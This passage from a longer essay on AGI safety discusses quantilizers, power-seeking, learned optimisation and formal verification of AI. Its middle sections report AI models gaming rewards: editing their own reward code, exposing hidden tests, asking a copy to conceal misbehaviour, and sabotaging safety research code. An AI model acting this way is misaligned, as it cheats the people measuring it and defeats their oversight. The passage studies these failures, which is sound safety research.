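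A bounded goal doesn't help much if the system still maximises its expected score, so the system also needs a limit on effort. For example, a machine might be told to make 100 paperclips, with a score of 1 for success and 0 for failure. After making them, it may be 99.9% sure that it has 100. Recounting them raises that to 99.99%, and better cameras raise it further. If buying cameras doesn't lower its score, the machine keeps buying them.

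Turner and Tadepalli formalized part of Omohundro's argument mathematically in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). For example, a system might be able to bring about any one of four outcomes, three of which require it to stay switched on. There are 24 ways to assign the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the outcomes, and 18 of those ways give the top score to an outcome that requires staying on. The more options a system keeps by staying on, the larger that share becomes.

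The calculation treats every assignment of scores alike, whereas developers choose goals and training data deliberately. It gives us good reason not to expect a carelessly chosen goal to be safe, but it doesn't show how likely a carefully trained system is to seek power.

### A million plans

The damage a flawed score does depends on how hard the system searches. For example, a machine might have 1,000,000 possible plans, 10 of which exploit a flaw in the score. These 10 plans score highest but would be disastrous. The score ranks the others correctly, and their real values are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

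| How the machine chooses | Chance of a disastrous plan | Average value of the other plans it picks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One plan at random | 1 in 100,000 | 50 |
| The best of 10 random plans | about 1 in 10,000 | 91 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 95 |
| At random from the top 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 99.5 |
| The best of all 1,000,000 | certain | none |

Full search is the only method in the table that fails every time, and even without the flaw it would gain less than a point over the top 1%. Taking the best of N random plans is fairly safe for small N, but with 100,000 draws the chance of a disastrous plan is about 63%. More computing power can therefore make the same program dangerous, even with the same goal.

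The right amount of searching depends on how bad a disaster would be. If it would do 1,000 units of harm, choosing from the top 1% is worth 99.5 − 1 = 98.5 on average, and choosing from the top 10% is worth about 95. If it would do 100,000 units of harm, the top 1% is worth slightly less than zero and the top 10% about 85. At 10 million units, even a random plan has a negative expected value, so people should leave the machine off.

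### Quantilizers

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Taylor proposed the quantilizer, a system that chooses at random from its best options. It needs a score, a fraction q and a base distribution γ, which gives the probability of each action before scoring. For example, γ might be how likely a person would be to take each action. The quantilizer ranks the actions by score, keeps the highest-scoring ones that together have probability q under γ, and draws one of them at random.

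Because it squeezes all its choices into a fraction q of the base distribution, it can make any action at most 1/q times as likely as before:

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q

Now let c(a) ≥ 0 be the hidden cost of an action, meaning harm that the score leaves out. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_γ[c]/q

A quantilizer that uses the top 1% therefore has an expected hidden cost at most 100 times the base distribution's, whatever the flaw in the score. In the example with a million plans, it reaches this limit exactly, raising the chance of disaster from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same cap on hidden cost gets a higher expected score. This is why the top 10% scores higher than the best of 10 in the table, though both have about the same chance of disaster.

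The bound is useful only if harmful actions are rare under the base distribution γ. If one human action in a million would start a war, a 1% quantilizer might start a war once in every 10,000 decisions. If γ gives every physically possible action the same probability, it reflects no human caution, and the argument about staying switched on applies to quantilizers too. Turner and Tadepalli analyse this case in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

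The bound also applies to each decision separately. If each decision carries an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 decisions is about 63%. MIRI acknowledges that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have extremely good or bad results.

Carey considered scores that can also underestimate an action. Suppose half of people's actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and half have a hidden cost of 1,000, so the hidden effects average zero. If the harmful half scores slightly higher, perhaps because cutting corners saves money, a quantilizer will choose only harmful actions. When hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation of the base distribution carries a guarantee.

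Carey also tested quantilizers on three simple simulated tasks. In one, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward but was scored on leaning forward. A reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers learned from the highest-scoring of 3,835 human attempts, and the one that used the top 1% did much better than both the reinforcement learner and plain imitation. On the other two tasks, a car stuck between hills and a pinball game, quantilizers beat reinforcement learning but did somewhat worse than imitation. Only the pinball game met the conditions of Taylor's theorem, so the theory was a poor guide to where quantilizers would help.

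### Capping a symbolic planner

A symbolic planner with an explicit goal is the closest practical design to AIXI. It lists plans, predicts their results, scores them and chooses the one with the highest score. But that final choice is one line of code, which programmers can replace to make the planner stop after 10,000 plans, accept the first plan that scores at least 90, or choose at random from the top 1%. Anyone who can read the code can confirm that it contains the limit.

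A system that accepts the first plan scoring 90 might still build an unbounded optimiser to do the work, because that plan could easily score 90. MIRI points out that a quantilizer can avoid this if γ, the distribution it samples actions from, gives such bizarre plans a very low probability. A symbolic planner has no natural source for those probabilities, because it builds plans by combining permitted actions and has no record of which combinations a sensible person would consider. It could learn a model of human behaviour from data, but the limit would then depend on a model that people might not be able to read.

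Omohundro also doubted that limits would hold in a system able to change itself. He said that an intelligent machine would treat any barrier to improving itself as a problem to solve, for instance by building other agents to do what its own rules forbid. His argument assumes that the machine's goal gives it a reason to get around the limit. A planner that stops at a modest score and is penalized for every step has much less reason to do so than the chess robot, but its designers would have to set the penalty correctly.

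### Search inside a trained network

A language model trained only to predict text assigns probabilities to possible next words instead of ranking actions by a score, and software then draws one of those words. In Taylor's terms, this is close to drawing from γ itself, with q equal to 1. The model also provides a detailed estimate of what people would ordinarily do, which the symbolic planner lacks.

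Training may produce a network that searches for ways to reach an objective, even though nobody programmed it to search. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls such a network a mesa-optimiser. Gradient descent might favour a mesa-optimiser because search is compact. For example, a town with 1,000 addresses has 999,000 possible journeys from one address to another. A network could store a route for each, but a map and a method for finding routes would take far less space and would also work for journeys that were not in the training data.

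The network might also learn a different objective from the one its developers used to train it. If every training town has its station beside a clock tower, a network that heads for stations will earn the same score as one that heads for clock towers. Their behavior will differ only in a town where the station and the clock tower are far apart.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) reported signs of learned search in a chess network. In positions with a single best line of play, they could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. This shows that training can produce some look-ahead without anyone programming it, though looking a few moves ahead in chess is far from searching for plans in the world.

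Reinforcement learning brings networks closer to score-seeking because it makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty when the trained model drifts too far from the original, which *Explained simply quantilizers* compares to the quantilizer's base distribution. The penalty is weaker than Taylor's limit. If training reaches its optimum, the new probability of an answer y is

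p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β)

where p₀ is its original probability, r is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Take a flawed answer that starts at 1 in 100,000, with all the others earning the same lower reward. If the flawed answer's extra reward is 5β, its probability rises to about 1 in 700. If the extra reward is 12β, its probability rises to about 62%. A 1% quantilizer could never raise it above 1 in 1,000. A comment in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group, says that how to train a true quantilizer remains an open problem.

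### Reward and goals

Alex Turner argued in his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that a network can get high rewards without having reward as its goal. In the simplest reinforcement learning rule, reward multiplies the change to the weights after the network has acted. This strengthens whatever computation led to the action, and the network doesn't need to represent the reward for that to happen.

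Suppose a cleaning robot gets a reward for each piece of rubbish it puts in a bin. Training strengthens whatever leads it to pick up rubbish. If the robot never presses the button that delivers its reward, no update makes pressing the button more likely. It might later learn what the button does and still leave it alone, as many people who know that heroin feels good never try it. AIXI would press the button even if it had never done so before, because it calculates which action brings the most reward.

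The argument shows that training a network on reward doesn't necessarily make it want reward, contrary to what many discussions of AI risk assume, but it doesn't establish what the network will want. A robot with an unlimited desire for clean floors would cause the problems Omohundro described just as much as one that wanted unlimited reward. Developers also now train a single model on huge numbers of different tasks, and often the main thing these tasks share is that something scores the answer. Working out what the scorer will accept helps with nearly all of them, so training could strengthen that habit more than any interest in the tasks themselves.

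A 2024 experiment gives this worry some support. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison and colleagues trained a language model on a series of tasks whose scoring it could exploit, progressing from simple flattery to more elaborate cheating. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, which it had never seen in training. The model edited the code to raise its reward in only 45 of 32,768 trials, but a model without the earlier training never did so.

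### An upload's motives

A mathematician who badly wants to prove a theorem also gets hungry, misses friends and worries about what colleagues think. Many of these motives weaken once satisfied, as a second dinner appeals much less than the first. They also compete, so none of them controls the person's behaviour for long. An accurate upload would have the same motives and would therefore be much less like an unbounded optimiser than AIXI is.

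Carey's forum post *When to use quantilization* mentions brain emulation as a way to build AI that imitates human reasoning and so gets the safety guarantee of imitation. He says the drawback is that such AI could think faster than people but not better. The guarantee also assumes that the emulation faces the kinds of choices that people have already faced. An emulation might have to decide what to do with 10,000 copies of itself, which no person has ever had to do.

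Some human motives don't fade when satisfied. People with more money than they can spend often want more, and a person devoted to a cause may give up everything else for it. Developers could also remove the motives that limit the others. An employer would have good commercial reasons to switch off an upload's hunger, tiredness and boredom, and selection among copies would favour the most single-minded workers. In his talk, Omohundro attributed much irrational behaviour to conflicts between parts that are each rational. An upload that edited itself to remove such conflicts might lose the balance between motives that made it safe.

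### Reward hacking in 2026

Reward hacking is when a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. In June 2026, it was common enough in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to spoil METR's estimate of the model's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time (METR, 2026). On the software tasks used for the estimate, Sol's detected rate of cheating was higher than that of any public model METR had tested with the same standard software. In some intermediate submissions, Sol included code to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

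METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count it as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, and by that rule Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, and the first and last differ by a factor of about 24. This is an example of the million-plans problem in a real test, because the highest scores went to solutions the testers didn't want.

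Sol's behaviour is good evidence that strong training can produce models that break a task's rules to get high scores. The July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents were mainly trying to learn how a scorer worked, also supports this. So does OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), which reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely.

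None of this shows whether Sol had a goal that lasted beyond the task. A model that represents its score and tries to maximise it would cheat, but so would a model with a trained habit of using whatever gets past a test, and Turner's argument is consistent with either. METR thinks that prompts and exact task wording can also affect how often a model cheats. It would be better evidence of a long-term goal if a model gave up points now to gain something later, for example by deliberately failing a test so that its developers would give it more freedom. METR's tests mainly measured what Sol could do and weren't designed to look for this.

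Some incidents that OpenAI reported to METR are harder to explain as test-passing habits. In some of these, the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Hiding evidence could serve a plan that extends beyond the task, though it could also just protect the score.

Learning to reward hack may also lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated tests, and in one of them it tried to sabotage safety research code 12% of the time. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.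 The motives a model learns may therefore depend on whether cheating is presented as acceptable during training, as well as on whether it is rewarded.

METR found it reassuring that Sol's faults were so easy to see, because OpenAI's monitoring would probably also have caught something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to hide them. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

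## Whether safety could be proved

METR's tests could not settle whether Sol had goals beyond its tasks, and no set of tests can include every situation that an AGI might meet. A mathematical proof can cover them all. Formal verification uses such proofs to show that a program satisfies a precisely stated property, called its specification. People can prove properties of neural networks too, although supporters of symbolic AI often assume that only explicit code allows this. For both kinds of AI, the hardest part is finding a specification worth proving.

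### What a proof covers

Every verification theorem has the same form. For a program P, it establishes that

for every input x, if A(x) then S(x, P(x))

where A is the assumptions and S is the specification.

Suppose programmers prove that a sorting program always returns a list in ascending order. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list also satisfies this specification. The programmers need to add that the output contains exactly the same items as the input.

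A valid proof can also rest on assumptions that don't hold for the computer running the program. A program that averages two whole numbers by adding them and halving the result is provably correct if whole numbers can be any size. But many programs store them in 32 bits, so the largest number they can hold is 2,147,483,647. If such a program adds two billion to two billion, the sum typically wraps round to a negative number, and the program gives the average as −147,483,648.

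The best-known achievement of formal verification is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls the hardware and decides what every other program may do. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built seL4, gives its original size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The group verified 7,500 lines of the C, but not the assembly code or the code that starts the machine. The proof was 200,000 lines long. The whole project, including new tools and research, took about 25 person-years. Writing the kernel took just over two of those, and the parts of the proof specific to seL4 took about 11. At that rate, verifying a program with ten million lines would take nearly 15,000 person-years.

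According to the seL4 project, the verified code has never departed from its specification since the team finished the proof in 2009. In that time, people have found small defects in every kind of kernel code that the proof left out, and in the proof's assumptions about the compiler and the hardware. For some versions of seL4, later proofs also cover the machine code that the processor runs, so they don't depend on the compiler.

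Other proofs show that, in some configurations, seL4 stops programs from reading or changing one another's data without permission. This could help confine an AI of any kind. But if the owners authorise the AI to send email from their account, the kernel will not stop it from sending blackmail.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, to argue that nobody can prove an AI safe. The theorem shows that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless that property holds for all programs or for none.

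For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever send an email. To find out whether another program, Q, ever finishes, someone could write a program that runs Q with its email disabled and then sends an email. The new program sends an email exactly when Q finishes, so the checker would also show whether Q finishes. But Alan Turing had already proved that no procedure can determine this for every Q, so no such checker can exist.

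None of this prevents proofs about particular programs, such as seL4. A practical checker can return "don't know", and engineers can refuse to run any program without a proof. They may reject some safe programs, but they don't have to decide whether every possible program is safe.

Rice's theorem also gives symbolic AI no advantage, since it applies to readable programs too. If anything, it is less of an obstacle for a network with fixed weights and a fixed number of layers. Such a network always finishes, and a computer can store only finitely many inputs, so in principle someone could check them all. The theorem becomes relevant again when a language model can write notes to itself and run other programs with no time limit.

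### Splitting a network into cases

A fixed network is a mathematical function, so people can prove theorems about it. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The quickest way to find a limit on y is to work out the range of each part. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. The second ReLU does too, so y is at most 2.

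This bound is correct but too loose, because the two units can't be on at the same time. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second unit outputs 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, the first unit outputs 0 and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases prove that y never exceeds 1.

A network with n ReLUs has up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off, which is about a million for 20 ReLUs and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that a method that treats every ReLU as a choice between two cases may end up considering every combination.

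Verification programs avoid most of this work by calculating ranges first and splitting into cases only where the ranges are too loose. For example, if x₁ is between 0.6 and 1 and x₂ is between 0 and 0.4, then x₁ − x₂ is always positive. The first unit is then always on and the second always off, so the program can prove that y is at most 1 without splitting.

*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) introduced a method that delays splitting for as long as possible. In tests on a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions, the method handled networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. The paper also proved that checking properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so it belongs to a large family of equally hard problems, including many scheduling puzzles, that nobody knows how to solve quickly in every case.

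A logic puzzle shows where the difficulty comes from. The puzzle asks for a way to make a list of conditions true together, each of the form "a or b or c". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. The unit

ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

outputs 1 if all three are false and 0 if at least one is true. A network that adds up one such unit for every condition outputs 0 exactly when its input solves the puzzle. (It also needs some units to reject inputs between 0 and 1.) Proving that the output never reaches 0 therefore means proving that the puzzle has no solution, and with 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ possible solutions to rule out.

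This puzzle comes from symbolic logic, so a symbolic planner whose rules can express it faces the same difficulty. NP-completeness also describes only the worst cases, and many useful questions about real networks are much easier.

### What verifiers can prove about networks today

Researchers compare their tools each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. A tool earns 10 points for proving a property or finding a counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The report on the latest contest, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, covers networks like these:

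| Network | Number of weights | Property to prove |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence classifier | about 4,000 | every point in a region around a sentence gets the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | about 13,000 | the advice is right for a whole range of positions and speeds |
| Small vision transformer | about 70,000 | changing every colour value by up to 1/255 doesn't change the label |
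| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | changing between one and all 150,528 input values slightly doesn't change the label |

In the main part of the contest, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions (about 94%), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. Its total score implies that it settled at least one question about VGGNet16, the largest network.

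GPT-3 has more than 1,000 times as many weights as VGGNet16. The properties are also far simpler than "this system won't deceive anyone". They mostly concern small changes to one input, so an image classifier can pass while getting many other images wrong. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the organisers' report on the previous contest, described network verification as an open problem, and so does the 2026 report.

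The sentence classifiers come closest to the behaviour of an AI assistant. One of them detects when someone asks a chatbot whether it is a robot, so that the chatbot can answer honestly. Researchers rephrased each question in many ways and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, which is a point in 30-dimensional space. They then drew the smallest box containing all the versions and used the tools to try to prove that the classifier recognises every point inside it as that kind of question.

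Such a proof covers infinitely many points inside a box, but most of them correspond to no sentence anyone would write, and a new way of asking the question may fall outside the box. The proof also takes the language model's numbers as given, so most of the system that interprets the sentence remains unverified.

Developers can make proofs easier by training a network to have tight ranges, which follows the advice to restrict how people build a system. This training makes the network less accurate. Ordinary networks correctly identify well over 90% of a standard set of small pictures. One of the contest's networks trained for tight ranges identified 83.5%, and for 66% of the pictures α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of up to 2/255 in the colour values would alter the answer. A network trained to withstand changes four times as large identified only 57%, with proofs for 35%.

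The tools can be wrong too. The organisers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winner and 94 for the tool in fourth place. Some errors arise because a tool calculates with exact numbers while the computer running the network rounds them. The organisers want every tool to eventually produce a proof that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the tool.

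### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Interpretability can help with verification because someone who understands how a network works may not need to check every case. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) tested this on small transformers that pick the largest number in a list.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but nobody could do this for a system that reads whole documents. Suppose researchers find that the network gives most of its attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. They can then check how strongly each number draws attention compared with each other number, which takes only 64², or 4,096, comparisons. From these they can prove a minimum accuracy for all 16.8 million lists.

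The shorter proof usually guarantees a lower level of performance than the network achieves, because it has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. A bad explanation lowers this guaranteed minimum but can't make the guarantee false, which is why *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to grade explanations.

Gross and colleagues found that better understanding led to shorter proofs. Their main obstacle was a large number of small errors with no pattern. If an explanation leaves out 100 effects of up to 0.01 each, a proof has to allow for all of them acting in the same direction, for a total error of 1. If their directions are random, the total will usually be around 0.1. In a deep network, the errors from one layer feed into the next, so the worst-case bound soon becomes too loose to be useful. The experiments also covered only single-layer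 networks and left out a type of layer that large language models depend on.

### Estimating the risk instead

ARC wants to avoid this obstacle by giving up on certainty and estimating the risk from the network's structure, without waiting for a failure to appear in tests.

Suppose a catastrophe requires two unusual conditions inside a network, and each occurs for one input in 30,000. If they are independent, they occur together for about one input in 900 million. Testers who ran the model on 100 million inputs would probably see no catastrophe, but someone who knew about both conditions could calculate the risk immediately.

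The independence assumption may be badly wrong. If training has produced a hidden trigger that sets off both conditions, the catastrophe could happen for one input in 30,000. ARC answers that whenever such an estimate fails, some structure in the network must explain why, and researchers can add that structure to the calculation.

ARC plans to look for this structure during training, because it might be impossible to find afterwards. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code except how it responds to inputs. If a finished network were like that, analysing its weights would be hopeless. Once the estimates work, developers would train the model to lower its estimated risk. Training would then favour any weights whose risk is underestimated, so the estimation method would have to make such weights very hard to find.

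So far, ARC has a method for one simple type of network. The method estimates the network's average output for random inputs, and when the weights are random, it is usually more efficient than running the network on samples. Trained networks are harder because their weights are far from random, and ARC says it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding and using structure. Its plan also requires a mathematical function that scores how good or bad an outcome is. ARC has spent little time on this function recently, and notes that no concise set of mathematical rules captures morality well.

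### Nobody can specify "harmless"

The designers of a symbolic AI have this difficulty too. They might prove that a planner never chooses a plan if it predicts that someone will die. This is an advantage over a neural network, where nobody could say which weights hold the prediction. But the theorem covers only the planner's predictions. If its model of the world leaves out an allergy, the planner may approve a fatal prescription without violating the specification.

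More ambitious specifications are hard even to write. MIRI's *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* considers replacing "don't deceive" with a rule against communicating information the AI believes to be false. The rule would still allow the AI to mislead people by leaving things out or being unhelpfully literal. Proving that an AI doesn't deceive people would require a definition of deception that covers such cases, which a child learns to recognise without one.

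The specifications that a system can be proved to meet are often too narrow to guarantee safety, and those that would guarantee it are too vague for a proof. For example, the makers of a machine that produces DNA to order could prove that it never produces a sequence on a list of known pathogens, but it might still produce the DNA of a new pathogen. To prove that it never produces anything that could cause an epidemic, they would need a mathematical model of how any sequence would affect the human body and spread between people, and nobody has one.

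Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) nevertheless argue in *Provably safe systems* that proof is the only way people can be sure of controlling an AGI. However intelligent an AI becomes, it can't prove something false or do what is provably impossible. They propose that powerful programs should carry a proof that they meet their specifications, and that hardware should not run any program without one. DNA machines, drones and the factories that make AI chips would also check for a proof before acting.

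The plan relies on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, is only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore accept a proof from an AI they don't trust, just as they can check a solved sudoku without knowing who solved it.

Tegmark and Omohundro would keep people in charge of the specifications, with AI helping to make sure that nothing is missing. They suggest starting with goals that are easier to define than "don't drive humanity extinct". One of their examples is a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials. Such a computer would be very valuable, but its specification can still miss what people want, because a thief who tricks an employee into revealing a password has valid credentials.

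### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and 16 colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, set out a more general version of the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. This version combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that checks whether the AI's behaviour would meet the specification in that model. The guarantee can be a probability, so the world model doesn't have to predict exactly what will happen.

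Suppose the verifier proves that, if the world model is right, the chance of serious harm is at most ε. If δ is the chance that the model is wrong in some way that matters, then

chance of harm ≤ ε + δ

With ε at one in a million and δ at 1%, the total is still about 1%. Reducing ε further would lower the total by almost nothing, so most further gains in safety would have to come from a better model of the world. MIRI made a similar point when it described proofs about AGI as "especially strong probabilistic evidence" rather than certainty.

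The British research agency ARIA has funded a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop tools for this approach. No leading general-purpose AI comes with such a guarantee, and the verification contests show that existing tools are far from providing one.

Andrew Dickson argued in his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that strong guarantees about the physical world are unrealistic in the near term. Proofs are about symbols and apply to physical things only through a model. Models of the threats that worry people most, such as engineered pandemics, would need far more detail about biology and human behaviour than science can provide. Even with a perfect model, people couldn't measure the starting conditions accurately enough. Someone could also tamper with a machine after it was proved safe, so people would have to keep inspecting it.

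Supporters can reply that engineers don't need to predict everything. Bridge builders don't know which lorries will cross a bridge, but they can show that it would hold loads heavier than any they expect. Similarly, a robot's makers could limit the force of its arm to a level that doesn't break bones, without modelling how each person will move. Inside a computer, the model can be nearly complete, as it is for seL4, so proofs could at least make it much harder for an AI to break into other systems.

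These replies work well for machines with narrow jobs but less well for an AGI that talks to people, because nobody knows how much conversation is safe. A single message might persuade an official to hand over a password or a scientist to run a dangerous experiment. Ruling this out would require very tight limits on what the AI can say, which would make it much less useful. Dickson's objection is therefore strongest for AGIs that talk to people, which are also the systems that most need a guarantee of safety.

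### Programs that neural networks write

Tegmark and Omohundro consider neural networks too messy to verify, so they don't expect the powerful programs that people deploy to be neural networks. They want neural networks to discover how to do a task, write an ordinary program that does it, and prove that the program meets its specification. People would then run only that program.

This approach would use a neural network to do the work that made symbolic AI so slow to build, and the result would be explicit code with a proof. Even if the network were unreliable or hostile, an independent checker would reject any false proof. AI could also reduce the cost that limited seL4. By 2022, a system from Meta could prove 82.6% of a set of Metamath theorems, and AI has since become much better at mathematics and programming.

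The 2026 verification contest gives an example of how well AI can write this kind of software. Vibecheck, written over two months with Claude Code, mostly using Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model, came second. It settled 3,108 questions, 56 fewer than the winner, and isn't on the organisers' list of tools with incorrect results. But this evidence comes from testing, and nobody has proved that Vibecheck is correct.

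A hostile network could still exploit a gap in the specification. If people ask only for a list in ascending order, it can supply a program that returns an empty list and a valid proof that the program meets the specification. People would probably notice that, but they might miss a program that controls a power station correctly while leaking information through the timing of its actions, if nobody thought to specify timing.

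It is also unclear how much of an AGI's ability could fit into a program like this. Nobody can write a precise specification for a good translation or a helpful answer, and a program that translated well would need most of the knowledge now stored in a network's weights. Tegmark and Omohundro hope that interpretability tools will eventually convert that knowledge into code. Until then, the method suits the software around an AGI better than the AGI itself.

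That could still prevent some serious accidents. People can specify and prove isolation, which failed in the July attack on Hugging Face. The break-ins by Anthropic's models resulted from a faulty set-up. The seL4 proofs assume a correct set-up, but some versions come with a verified program that configures the system from a written description. The people running the tests would still have to write that description correctly.

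### Trusting a successor

The Friendly AI plan needed a different kind of proof, because each version of its seed AI had to show that the next would keep the same goal. MIRI's *Groundwork* describes it as tolerable for such an AI to occasionally introduce errors into its speech synthesis, but calls for strong assurance about the part that approves changes.

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) described a basic difficulty with this. Imagine an AI that takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to switch on a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it has to show that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. For every statement φ of the form "this action is safe", it needs T to prove

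if T proves φ, then φ is true

The logician Martin Löb showed that if a formal system T can prove the sentence "if T proves φ, then φ is true" for some φ, then T can also prove φ itself. So if an AI that reasons in T could prove that its successor's reasoning is reliable about every action, it could also prove that every action is safe, including the disastrous ones. A system that proves only true things can't do this, so the AI can't approve a successor as good at reasoning as itself.

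An AI can approve a successor that uses a weaker formal theory than its own. Let T₁ be a theory T₀ with the added assumption that T₀'s proofs are reliable, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An AI that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉. After 100 rewrites, the AI uses T₀ and can't approve another successor. An AI that is supposed to become more capable would therefore lose some of its power to prove things with each rewrite.

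The problem affects an AI that requires a general proof of its successor's reliability. Smaller changes don't require one. To replace its memory routine with a faster one, a seed AI only has to prove that the new routine always returns the same result as the old. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found partial workarounds for larger changes, but each had its own problems.

Making an AI more trusting of its successors can cause the opposite failure, which MIRI calls the procrastination paradox. Suppose an AI has to press a button at some point, and any day will do. Each day it concludes that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed, so it doesn't press it today. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, and no version ever presses it.

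Neural networks avoid these paradoxes because they don't have to prove anything before they act. A network that helps to train its successor can test it, as people do now. But testing doesn't provide the guarantee that made the Friendly AI plan attractive.

### What people could prove about an upload

The makers of an emulation could prove that their software correctly calculates each step of the neuron model. They could not prove that the model matches the brain, because that depends on the accuracy of the scan and on facts about neurons that only experiments can establish.

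People could prove that every step of the calculations is accurate, but if brains are chaotic, as Sandberg and Bostrom thought likely, they could not prove that the upload will do exactly what the original person would have done. Suppose rounding introduces an error of one part in 10¹⁵, and the error doubles every tenth of a second. After 50 doublings, or five seconds, it is as large as the signal itself.

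A proof that an upload perfectly copied a particular person's brain would show only that the upload behaves like that person. There would still be no theorem about how that person behaves, because nobody designed the brain to meet a specification. A proof that the upload would never betray anyone would need a definition of betrayal and would have to cover how billions of neurons respond to every possible experience.

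People could prove more about the computer that runs the upload than about the upload itself. A verified kernel could prevent other programs from altering or copying the upload without permission. That would help a trustworthy upload stay that way, but its makers would still have to judge its character from what they knew of the person and what the upload said and did.

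## Whether a safer alternative could be built first

An upload of a trustworthy person might be safer than any neural network, but that would be little help if neural-network AGI arrived twenty years earlier. Neural networks are far ahead, so anyone who prefers another kind of AGI has to explain how it could catch up, or which developers would wait for it. Trying to build an alternative could also make things worse if the project stalled halfway and left other developers with partial results they could use.

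### Cyc

Cyc is the longest-running attempt to build general intelligence from written knowledge. Lenat started it in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and moved it to his own company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s. His staff wrote down facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them, for instance that nobody can be in two places at once.

Lenat's 1989 forecast implied that Cyc would have about 50 million entries by the end of 1994. In 2017 it had about 24.5 million, though the two counts may not measure the same thing. By then Cyc had taken well over 1,000 person-years of work, which would cost more than $150 million at $150,000 per person-year.

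Cyc did find customers, including the Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital that used it to turn medical researchers' questions into searches of patient records. But Cyc never became able to learn mostly by itself, and Lenat died in 2023.

One failed project doesn't show that symbolic AI is hopeless, especially since Cyc's budget over three decades was small by the standards of modern AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that training GPT-4 alone cost more than $100 million.

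### Whether intelligence needs many simple units

More money might not have helped. In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, 1a3orn argues that general intelligence probably requires a huge number of simple, similar units connected together, or something equivalent.

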